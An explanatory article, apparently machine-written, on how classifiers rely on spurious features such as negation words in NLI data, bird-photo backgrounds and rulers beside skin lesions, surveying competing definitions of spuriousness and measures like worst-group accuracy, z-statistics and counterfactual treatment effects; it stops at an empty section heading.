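# Testing AI models for reliance on spurious features, and finding dataset biases automatically

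## Background: cues that predict the right answer for the wrong reason

A machine learning model can score well on a test by using a spurious feature, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the test data but has nothing to do with the task. A feature is any property of an input that a model could use, such as a word in a sentence, the background of a photograph or the length of an answer. Core features are those the task's designers intend the model to use. The distinction matters because a spurious feature may stop predicting the right answer on data from another source.

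The usual illustration is Clever Hans, a horse owned by a former mathematics teacher named von Osten. In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched Hans answer questions about arithmetic, spelling and the calendar by tapping a hoof. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, looked for deliberate signals and found none. A month later, the psychologist Carl Stumpf and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst began controlled experiments, which Pfungst describes in detail in *Clever Hans* (1911).

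Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When he showed Hans a number on a card and the questioner knew the number, the horse tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present could see the card, Hans was right in 8% of 49 trials. Pfungst mixed the two kinds together so that fatigue could not explain the failures. He then put large blinders on Hans, who got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

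The cue was the questioner's posture. Hans began to tap when questioners leaned forward very slightly to watch his hoof, and he stopped when they raised their heads by a tiny amount, without knowing it, as the count reached the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the cue on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. He got 14 in the same way when he asked for the sum of 3 and 4.

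In an ordinary exhibition the questioner knew the answer, so a horse that could add and a horse that could read posture would have performed equally well. More exhibitions of that kind could not have shown which ability the horse had. To find out, Pfungst had to create situations in which the questioner's posture did not indicate the right answer.

### Training data, test data and what they share

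A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Developers fit it to a training set of correctly labeled inputs, then measure its accuracy on a test set of inputs it has not seen. They usually create both sets by shuffling one large collection and splitting it, so the test set is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as the training data.

This procedure catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, since memorised answers don't help with new inputs. It does not catch a model that relies on a spurious feature. If the way people collected or labelled the data made a feature correlate with a label, that correlation, called a dataset bias, appears in both the training examples and the held-back ones.

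*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy case, a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more pictures from the same distribution cannot show which rule the network learned, because all three give the same answers on them.

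A standard example comes from natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For instance, "A woman is playing a guitar on the porch" contradicts "The woman is not holding an instrument" but implies "The woman is not asleep". Both second sentences contain "not", so the word alone doesn't determine the answer. In widely used NLI datasets, however, negation words appear disproportionately in contradictions. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that models tend to answer "contradiction" whenever the input contains a word such as "never" or "no".

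The survey traces many of these biases to how researchers build datasets. They pay crowd workers to write part of each example, and the workers fall into habits. For instance, when the second sentence follows from the first, it is shorter on average than when the first leaves its truth open, apparently because workers write it by deleting words from the first. Negation probably became a cue for contradiction in a similar way, because workers who have to contradict many sentences an hour can do so by inserting "not".

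The best-known image example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A classifier that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of the training images. It would be right on only half of the test images, because the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

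The designers already knew which cue they were worried about and chose the even split deliberately. If they had held out a random part of the training images as the test set, the background rule would have scored about 95% on it too.

### How a high average hides the failure

Suppose an NLI test set has 1,000 sentence pairs and, for simplicity, only two labels, "contradiction" and "not a contradiction". One classifier answers "contradiction" exactly when the second sentence contains a negation word. Another compares the two sentences instead of relying on that cue, and has the same error rate on every type of pair.

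| Group of examples | Pairs | Cue-only rule, correct | Sentence-comparing model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, with negation word | 450 | 450 (100%) | 405 (90%) |
| Not a contradiction, no negation word | 450 | 450 (100%) | 405 (90%) |
| Contradiction, no negation word | 50 | 0 (0%) | 45 (90%) |
| Not a contradiction, with negation word | 50 | 0 (0%) | 45 (90%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

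Both classifiers have an accuracy of 90%, so a leaderboard would rank them equally. The cue-only rule is a shortcut, which is a decision rule based on spurious features that works on the usual test set and fails elsewhere. It gets all 100 exceptions wrong. On a test set with 250 pairs in each group, it would score 50%, while the other model would still score 90%.

Worst-group accuracy distinguishes the two models. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) defines it as accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the test set and the model is right on a fraction $a_g$ of that group, then overall accuracy is $\sum_g p_g a_g$ and worst-group accuracy is $\min_g a_g$. In the table, worst-group accuracy is 0% for the cue-only rule and 90% for the other model. Failing on every example in a group lowers overall accuracy by at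 most $p_g$, so a small group has little effect on the total. Sagawa and colleagues also used a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still be right on more than 99% of the collection.

Trained models rarely follow a cue as strictly as the rule in the table. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that a model trained the ordinary way on Waterbirds classified 60% of the minority images correctly. A classifier that used only the background would have scored zero on those images, so this model evidently also used the bird. A training method that was given every image's correct group reached 83%.

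That method had a large advantage that worst-group accuracy also depends on: somebody had already named the cue and recorded whether it was present in each example. If we divide the 1,000 invented pairs by a property unrelated to negation, such as whether the first sentence mentions an animal, the cue-only rule will score about 90% in every group, and worst-group accuracy will not reveal the failure.

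### Why models pick up the easy feature

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on those new examples but fail on out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source, where the intended rule still works. Much of the paper is spent arguing that failures which specialists in vision, language and robotics had treated separately can all be described as shortcut learning.

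One of its cases is a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could combine that with how common pneumonia was among each hospital's patients. This let it predict fairly well with very little information about the patients' lungs.

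Why would training settle on such a rule when the lungs are in the picture too? Part of the answer is that nothing in the training signal rules it out. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that a bird classifier receives images and labels and no account of what makes a bird a waterbird. Any rule that reproduces the labels satisfies the objective. Among the rules that do, training tends to find the one that is easier to learn, and Geirhos and colleagues name four things that determine which one that is:

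- The architecture of the model. The star-and-moon network could use position because of how its layers were connected; a convolutional network, the common design for images, would not have been able to.
- The training data. Shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when developers collect more of the same.
- The loss function, which is the quantity that training minimises. The most common one for classifiers gives a network little reason to go on learning once it has found a simple predictor.
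- The optimisation procedure. Standard methods favour simple functions.

When a model learns a shortcut also seems to matter. Du and colleagues cite work on reading comprehension in which models learned the shortcut within the first few training steps, and this affected whether they later learned anything better.

This account depends on the idea of an "easy" feature, and there is some danger of calling a feature easy simply because a model learned it. Geirhos and colleagues write at one point that deep networks always learn the easiest possible solution, which looks too strong. Steinmann and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes learn a spurious feature even when it is no easier to learn than the core one. Noise can also affect which feature a model learns. If the birds are blurred or half hidden and the backgrounds are clear, the background may be the better predictor in that dataset.

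The evidence on model size is mixed too. Steinmann and colleagues report that very large networks can be more prone to shortcuts, because they can memorise the exceptions individually instead of learning a rule that covers them. Du and colleagues report that larger versions of the same language model lose less accuracy on out-of-distribution tests than smaller ones. The two findings may be compatible, since the language models had already learned from a lot of general text before training on the biased dataset, but neither survey settles the question.

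### Two proposals

The survey by Du and colleagues, published in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2023, covers models of its time, most of which had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Developers had trained each model further on labelled examples of a single task. BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, lost more than 20% of its accuracy on out-of-distribution tests for three language tasks. Such figures don't measure how much current models rely on spurious features. But the reasoning about test sets does not depend on the model, and researchers have drawn two proposals from it.

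One proposal is to test models more widely. Geirhos and colleagues want out-of-distribution tests to become standard, and they ask that each test differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard for current models. The last condition keeps a test useful, but it also means that a low score partly reflects how its designers chose the test. Du and colleagues call for evaluation sets that cover more tasks and more kinds of bias. The biases they list involve individual words, overlap between the two texts in an input, the position of the answer within a passage, and writing style.

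Such a list contains only biases that somebody has already thought of, so the other proposal is to look for biases that nobody has listed. Du and colleagues write that language tasks may contain biases that are "not fully known even by domain experts", and that a model that can no longer use one shortcut may turn to another. Their remedy is to put more human common-sense knowledge into training. Other researchers have tried to automate the search. Steinmann and colleagues, who review these attempts, observe that most ways of correcting a model require someone to know the shortcut first, and that a search without a human judge must rely on assumptions about what shortcuts look like.

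When a dataset contains exceptions to a spurious correlation, such as the 56 waterbirds over land among the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, a search can look for examples that are unusually hard for a model. It is common to assume that a dataset has at least a few exceptions, but it may have none. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes experiments on a version of Waterbirds with all the exceptions removed from the training set. Every waterbird in that set is over water and every landbird is over land, so the labels can't show whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds.

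## What makes a feature spurious

In Waterbirds, the background is spurious only because the designers wanted a bird classifier. If they had wanted a background classifier, the birds would be the spurious feature. Several researchers have looked for a definition based on more than the designer's intent, but their definitions classify even familiar examples differently.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, for instance because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both variables. Machine learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 4% of them. The most common definition, in 44%, was that a spurious correlation fails to hold on new data. Others were based on relevance to the task (36%), harm (28%)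 or what a person would use (18%), and some papers combined several of these. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so the most common definition depends on which new data researchers mean, and Bell and Wang observe that they rarely specify this.

Four cases are useful for comparing the definitions:

- The word "not" in NLI, where it often goes with contradictions.
- The word "excellent" in a film review, where the task is to decide whether the review is favourable.
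- The limbs of a dog in a photograph, where the task is to name the animal.
- A ruler beside a skin lesion in a hospital photograph, where the task is to recognise melanoma. Annotators found 3,445 cases of ruler marks in ISIC 2019, a public training set of lesion images, according to *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026).

Most people would want a model to use "excellent" and the limbs, ignore the ruler, and use "not" only together with the rest of the sentence pair.

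### Treating every single-word correlation as spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose the most sweeping definition. Their argument is about language, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of a sentence comes from combining many pieces, each of which reveals little about the whole by itself.
2. A word can therefore occur in contexts that cancel or reverse what it usually suggests. "Amazing" turns up in hostile reviews through negation, sarcasm or metaphor, and a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone.
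3. A test of language understanding should give no credit for knowing which labels single words go with. If $x_i$ stands for the presence of word $i$ and there are $|Y|$ possible labels, the data should satisfy $p(y \mid x_i) = 1/|Y|$ for every word and every label. A task that meets this condition is a "competency problem".
4. Where real data depart from the condition, the departure reflects how people chose or wrote the examples. A model that learns it has learned something other than how words combine into meaning.

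On this view every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, "excellent" and "not" included.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. A word that can appear with either label need not appear with both equally often, and in real film reviews "amazing" is mostly praise. Gardner and colleagues accept this and write that the correlation is useful for building an accurate review classifier. They say it needs removing only if the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Their condition is therefore a requirement for that kind of test, not a claim about how people use words.

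Gardner and colleagues also allow an exception. In one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". When the verb is "have" and the phrase begins with "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or odd constructions. They do not count this correlation as an artifact, their word for a spurious correlation produced by data collection. It is a fact about English, but no statistic computed from the dataset would distinguish it from an accident of collection.

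### The z-statistic and the size of the dataset

The definition does have a great practical advantage, which is that anyone with the data can check it. Suppose a word occurs $n$ times, and a fraction $\hat{p}$ of those occurrences are in examples with a given label. If the word carried no information, the expected fraction would be $p_0$, which is 1/2 for two equally common labels and 1/3 for three. The test statistic is

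$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The statistic $z$ is the gap between the observed and expected fractions, measured in standard errors. Because the test covers every word in the vocabulary, some words would look significant by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divide their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words. In SNLI, a large NLI dataset with 28,000 words, a word needs a $z$ of about 5 to count as significant.

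In a dataset with three labels, a word that occurs 30 times, 60% of them in contradictions, would have a $z$ of 3.1, which is below the threshold. A word that occurs 3,000 times, 40% of them in contradictions, would have a $z$ of 7.7, well above it. Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which would put the rare word first because, when labels are balanced, it ranks words by $\hat{p}$ alone. In SNLI, the words with the highest $z$ for the "neutral" label (the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second) were "for" and "to", which few people would have suspected.

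To see how such correlations arise, Gardner and colleagues model a biased collector. The collector draws examples from a source in which the word is uninformative. Whenever the word appears with a negative label, the collector discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. For every positive example with the word that survives, $1-r$ negative ones do, so the share of positive labels among examples with the word becomes

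$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The model is meant as an approximation of the outcome of many kinds of human bias, since nobody builds datasets in exactly this way. If the collector discards one in ten negative reviews that contain "excellent", 52.6% of the remaining reviews with that word will be positive. The table shows the expected $z$ as the dataset grows, and the share of positive labels needed to reach a $z$ of 5.

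| Occurrences of "excellent" | Expected share positive | Expected $z$ | Share needed for $z$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.6% | 0.5 | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 1.7 | 57.9% |
| 10,000 | 52.6% | 5.3 | 52.5% |
| 100,000 | 52.6% | 16.6 | 50.8% |

More data from the same collector doesn't change the bias, but the standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $z$ grows with $\sqrt{n}$. A larger dataset therefore has more words with significant correlations. Gardner and colleagues found this in SNLI, where a random 24% sample had far fewer artifacts than the full dataset.

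A high $z$ is strong evidence that a correlation exists, but by the same arithmetic, the correlation may be tiny. Tiny correlations matter only if models learn them, and there is some evidence that they do. Gardner and colleagues took a small language model trained on SNLI and gave it one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-$z$ words. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they point out, so the result may not carry over to words in full sentences.

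### Why single words are an arbitrary place to stop

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that by this argument correlations with word pairs should be spurious too, because context can reverse a pair of words just as it can reverse a single word. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the condition. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

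If designers balance pairs of words, the same reasoning applies to triples, and so on up to the length of the longest text. At that point no combination of words predicts the answer, so there is nothing left to learn. XOR is the smallest example. Its output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so neither input is informative alone, but the two together determine the output. Balancing the pairs as well would mean including every pair with both outputs. Gardner and colleagues concede in a footnote that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is "somewhat arbitrary".

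Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that all these correlations should be removed. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume so. A model trained on a dataset without such regularities would not learn these reasonable defaults. They contrast "not" with "cat", which is also correlated with contradiction in SNLI. Negating a sentence is one way to contradict it, but the correlation with "cat" has no apparent reason outside the dataset. Under Gardner and colleagues' definition, the two words have the same status.

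### Changing the feature and asking about the label

Under a causal definition, a feature is spurious if changing it would leave the true label the same. This separates these cases, because the review stays favourable if we replace the director's name but not if we replace "excellent" with "dreadful".

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the idea into a requirement on models. Let $Z$ be some property that should not influence the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the input we would have seen if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

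$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, ignoring cases of probability zero. For example, a model that judges the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". The formula constrains the model's output and does not mention the true label. It is up to the analyst to choose $Z$, usually by considering what would happen to the true label.

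The association between $Z$ and the label may come from a common cause. For example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and readers of book reviews may also be quicker to mark a review as helpful, so positive sentiment will predict helpfulness. The association may also come from how the data were selected. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then genre will predict the score. Either kind of association can change from one dataset to the next while the relation between the words and their meaning stays the same, so the features that are spurious under the causal definition are often the same ones that fail on new data.

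Veitch and colleagues show that it also matters whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. In MNLI, an NLI dataset that covers many genres, workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label causes the text. When the label causes the text, an invariant model's output must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. When the text causes the label and a common cause produced the association between $Z$ and the label, the output must be independent of $Z$ across the whole dataset. Veitch and colleagues trained models on MNLI with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, taking $Z$ to be the presence of a negation word. The penalty that matched the causal direction greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the mismatched one did not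 improve it over ordinary training.

Whether a simple causal test works for the ruler depends on the causal direction between image and label. To determine that direction, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether someone could have changed the label by editing the image beforehand. If a doctor labels a lesion "suspicious" by looking at the photograph, the answer is yes. Erasing the ruler would presumably not change the doctor's label, while erasing the lesion would, so the test correctly classifies only the ruler as spurious. But if the label comes from a biopsy, no edit to the photograph can affect it, so the test would classify every pixel as spurious, including those that show the lesion.

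For data of this kind, one can ask the reverse question, whether the feature would have been different if the label had been different. Suppose doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. A ruler is then more likely to appear beside a melanoma than beside a harmless mole, partly because of the disease, so the ruler does not count as spurious under the reversed test either. A better reason to exclude it is that it reflects a doctor's existing suspicion, while the model is supposed to judge the lesion from the skin. Analysts who exclude the ruler for this reason can still require that the model's predictions stay the same whether or not a ruler is present. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) includes a test set for this purpose, made by digitally superimposing rulers on lesion photographs.

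### Correlation without effect, and effect without correlation

The statistical and causal definitions can give different answers. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with a toy grammar for sentences such as "the pizza is delicious". Each sentence has a subject (pizza or sushi), a verb that may be negated, and an adjective that may be positive or negative. Half of the sentences express positive sentiment.

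The number $\alpha$, between −1 and 1, sets the correlation between the food and the sentiment. The grammar produces positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and the two other combinations with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, then 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence does not change its sentiment, so "pizza" is correlated with the label but has no effect on it. A model that relied on the word would make mistakes if the reviewers came from a group that preferred sushi.

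Two more numbers control how the sentences express a sentiment. A positive sentence uses a plain verb and a positive adjective ("is delicious") with probability $\beta_+$, and otherwise negates a negative adjective ("isn't disappointing"). A negative sentence uses a plain verb and a negative adjective ("is disappointing") with probability $\beta_-$, and otherwise negates a positive one ("isn't delicious"). If both numbers are 1/2, all four forms are equally common. "Delicious" and "isn't" then each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences. Neither word by itself is correlated with the sentiment, but both have an effect on it, because changing either one reverses the sentiment.

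The balance is very fragile, because negation is uninformative only if $\beta_+ = \beta_-$, and the adjective only if $\beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-$. Suppose writers use negation in 5% of positive sentences and 20% of negative ones, perhaps because "isn't delicious" is a polite way to complain. Then 80% of the negated sentences are negative, even though the data collection wasn't flawed. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in realistic language will be correlated with the label, so a feature must be correlated with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation is far from sufficient.

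Neither definition gives a reason to treat "not" differently from the adjective. Both words affect the label, and designers could adjust the data to make either one uninformative. Yet negation was one of the examples that first drew researchers' attention to spurious correlations in language, and many still feel that a model should not rely on it. Eisenstein argues that the distinction has to come from knowledge of the task.

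### Features that are needed but not enough

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to make that distinction. They separate two questions that the causal definition runs together. For an example that has a certain feature and a label $y$, the probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else took the feature's place:

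$$\mathrm{PN}(c) = \Pr\big(L_{\text{without}} \neq y \mid F = 1,\; C = c,\; L = y\big)$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, $C$ is the rest of the input, $L$ is the actual label, and $L_{\text{without}}$ is the label the example would have had after the change. The probability of sufficiency concerns an example that has neither the feature nor the label, and it is the chance that adding the feature would change the label to $y$. If $L_{\text{with}}$ is the label after the addition, then

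$$\mathrm{PS}(c) = \Pr\big(L_{\text{with}} = y \mid F = 0,\; C = c,\; L \neq y\big)$$

Averaging over contexts gives a feature one probability of necessity and one probability of sufficiency (PS) for a given label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so it is irrelevant. "Not" in NLI scores high on necessity, because deleting it from "The differential will not grow" can turn a contradiction into something else. It scores low on sufficiency, because many sentences with "not" don't contradict the premise. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$. Both features are therefore spurious, the name because it is irrelevant and "not" because it doesn't determine the label by itself. A sentence such as "the movie is brilliant" would score high on sufficiency, since adding it to a neutral review probably makes the review positive. The single word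 "excellent" would score lower, because "an excellent cast, wasted" is not praise. Taken strictly, the definition makes almost everything in language spurious, so Joshi and colleagues suggest accepting features whose sufficiency is high but not perfect.

A feature's importance varies between examples, which the averages don't show. If a reviewer writes that a film "was on a similar level as Titanic", the sentiment depends heavily on the name of the other film. Estimates of necessity also depend on what replaces the feature. Replacing "excellent" with "dreadful" changes the sentiment but replacing it with "superb" doesn't, so the estimate depends on how often each kind of replacement comes up.

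Reliance on an irrelevant feature is easy to test for. If changing the director's name changes the model's prediction, the model is relying on the name. Removing the word "not" is useless as a test, because a model that understands the sentence *should* change its answer. The concern is that the model treats "not" as enough to determine the label by itself. To test for that, a tester has to keep the word and change the rest of the input until the correct label changes. The model may then fail because of the new material rather than because it relies on "not".

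Joshi and colleagues found this problem with another necessary feature, word overlap between the two sentences of an NLI pair. They tested RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on pairs with high overlap in which the first sentence did not imply the second. It got 93.6% of the MNLI pairs right but only 56.2% of the pairs from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliar grammar.

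The distinction also affects attempts to repair a model. Joshi and colleagues used a technique that deletes a feature from a model's internal representation. Deleting a pair of exclamation marks that they had planted in the data as an irrelevant cue barely changed accuracy, but deleting word overlap reduced it sharply, because the model needed overlap in combination with other information.

### Parts of the object

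For photographs, *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) takes a more concrete approach. It calls a visual attribute core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. Fingers, for example, are spurious for the class "band aid". To build a dataset for detecting reliance on spurious attributes, Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers to judge 1,160 pairings of an object class with a visual pattern. They counted the pattern as spurious if most of the workers who saw the pairing placed it outside the main object, which happened for 160 pairings.

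In early trials, Singla and Feizi told workers that an attribute was spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Workers reasonably marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", since a dog is still recognisable with its legs out of view. Singla and Feizi then changed the instructions to ask about parts of the object.

The workers had applied the causal definition correctly, but it gave an unhelpful answer because features are often redundant. A photograph of a dog contains a head, a coat, a tail and legs, and the dog would still be recognizable if any one of them were missing, so hardly any part is necessary. By the same test, "excellent" is unnecessary in a review that also contains "superb" and "unforgettable". Sufficiency is a better test here, since a picture that shows a dog's legs does show a dog.

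Asking whether a feature is part of the object gives the right answer for both the limbs and the ruler, but the test is hard to apply to text, since a favourable review has no parts in the sense that a dog does. It also assumes that nothing outside the object is legitimate evidence. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) lists rulers among seven artifacts that might bias a lesion classifier, but warns against discarding the whole background, because the skin around a lesion may help with the diagnosis. What counts as the object also depends on the label. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The photograph is labelled "tench", so only the fish counts as the object. If the label were "angler", which is not among the available labels, the person would be the core feature.

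Once someone has divided the features into core and spurious, they can measure how strongly a dataset favours the spurious ones. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) do this in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* with unique information, the information about the label that the spurious features carry and the core features do not. In Waterbirds, they estimated that the background had more unique information than the bird did, and worst-group accuracy rose as they reduced the background's unique information. The result depends on how they represent the images. If the bird is fully visible and determines the label, the background cannot add any information, so the estimate is presumably positive because compressing each image into a few clusters loses detail about the bird.

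### What has to come from outside the data

The table applies the definitions to the four cases. It assumes that a doctor labelled the lesions by looking at the photographs.

| A feature is spurious if... | "Not" in NLI | "Excellent" in a review | Limbs of a dog | Ruler by a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is a single word that predicts the label | Spurious | Spurious | Does not apply | Does not apply |
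| changing it leaves the true label as it was | Not spurious | Usually not spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| it is not sufficient for the label | Spurious but necessary | Partly spurious | Not spurious | Spurious and irrelevant |
| it goes with the object but is not part of it | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not spurious | Spurious |

Joshi and colleagues' definition comes closest to classifying features the way most people would want, but it is also one of the hardest to apply. It requires estimating a feature's necessity and sufficiency, which means altering examples and having people relabel them. By contrast, a computer can calculate the $z$-statistic for every word in a dataset in minutes, given a list of words and an expected share for each label.

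Other inputs come from knowing how the dataset was made. Which of Veitch and colleagues' two conditions applies depends on whether the workers wrote sentences to fit labels or assigned labels to sentences. Castro and colleagues stress that such background details are usually the only way to work out the causal direction. Even then, Veitch and colleagues note that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because nobody observes the same review written with a different sentiment.

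Whether a feature is spurious also depends on what the task is for. The word "excellent" is a good feature for a company that wants to sort reviews, but a bad one for a researcher who wants to know whether a model understands sarcasm. A hospital that wanted to forecast its biopsy workload could sensibly let a model use the ruler, which might be a good sign that a doctor is about to order a biopsy. Bell and Wang conclude from their survey that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers or users expect. That seems right for one half of the usual informal definition, that the feature is not what the task is meant to test. The other half, that the feature predicts the label, can be measured by counting, and automatic methods can do this for far more features than a person could think to check.

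## When a model relies on a feature

Counting can show that rulers are correlated with melanoma in a collection of lesion photographs, but not whether or how a model trained on those photographs uses the rulers. Saying that a classifier has a problem with rulers could mean any of four things. Each has its own measure, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

| Claim | Measure |
|---|---|
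| The feature predicts the label in the data | Association, such as an odds ratio |
| The model's internal state encodes the feature | Decodability: how well a simple predictor recovers the feature from that state |
| The model's output depends on the feature | Average change in output when an edit adds or removes the feature |
| The dependence does harm | Error rate where the feature points to the wrong label, compared with similar examples that lack the feature |

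The odds ratio is the odds of the label among examples with the feature, divided by the odds among the rest. If 60 of 100 lesions photographed with a ruler are melanomas, and 20 of 100 photographed without one are, the odds ratio is (60/40)/(20/80), or 6. It describes only the data, so a model may not rely on a feature with a high odds ratio. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a word pattern with an odds ratio of 10 in the NLI dataset MNLI, but neither of the two models they tested relied on it.

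Error rates are closer to what most people care about, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a model mistakes 30% of harmless moles beside a ruler for melanoma, and 10% of those without one. The rulers may be misleading the model, or the moles that doctors measure may be harder to classify, even for a model that ignores rulers. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, raise this objection to comparing a model's performance with and without a suspected shortcut. To show that the ruler causes the errors, a tester has to change the ruler without changing the mole.

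### The average effect of a feature

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write this dependence as an average treatment effect, a quantity from causal inference. Let $X(1)$ be an input with the feature, $X(0)$ the same input without it, and $f$ the model's output. Then

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X(1)) - f(X(0))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. A dataset contains only one version of each input, so the tester has to make the other with a counterfactual edit, which is meant to change one feature and nothing else. Here is an invented example with four photographs, where the output is the probability of melanoma.

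| Photograph | Original has a ruler? | Output with ruler | Output without ruler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Melanoma B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mole C | No | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mole D | No | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The average effect is 0.20. Without edits, we could only compare the original photographs, whose average output is 0.90 with a ruler and 0.20 without. That gap of 0.70 is much larger than the ruler's effect because the lesions photographed with rulers are melanomas, and their appearance also raises the output. If the model diagnoses melanoma whenever the output is above 0.5, adding or removing a ruler changes only the diagnosis of mole C. For the two melanomas, the ruler pushes the output towards the right answer. So the model depends on rulers in three of the four cases, but this would cause a mistake in only one.

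Weng and colleagues applied this kind of test to real lesion photographs, using an image generator to add and remove rulers. They trained classifiers on three datasets, in which 100%, 75% and 50% of the malignant lesions had a ruler. In the 50% dataset, rulers were equally common beside malignant and harmless lesions.

| Malignant training images with a ruler | Average rise in output on adding a ruler | Average fall on removing one | Average absolute change |
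|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

The effect grows with the bias in the training data, as it should if the test works. Absolute changes can mislead because they ignore direction. In the last row, the average absolute change is 0.09 even though the signed changes are close to zero. Adding a ruler and removing one both raised the output slightly. The ruler itself can't easily explain this, so it may be a side effect of the editing.

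### Edits that change more than their target

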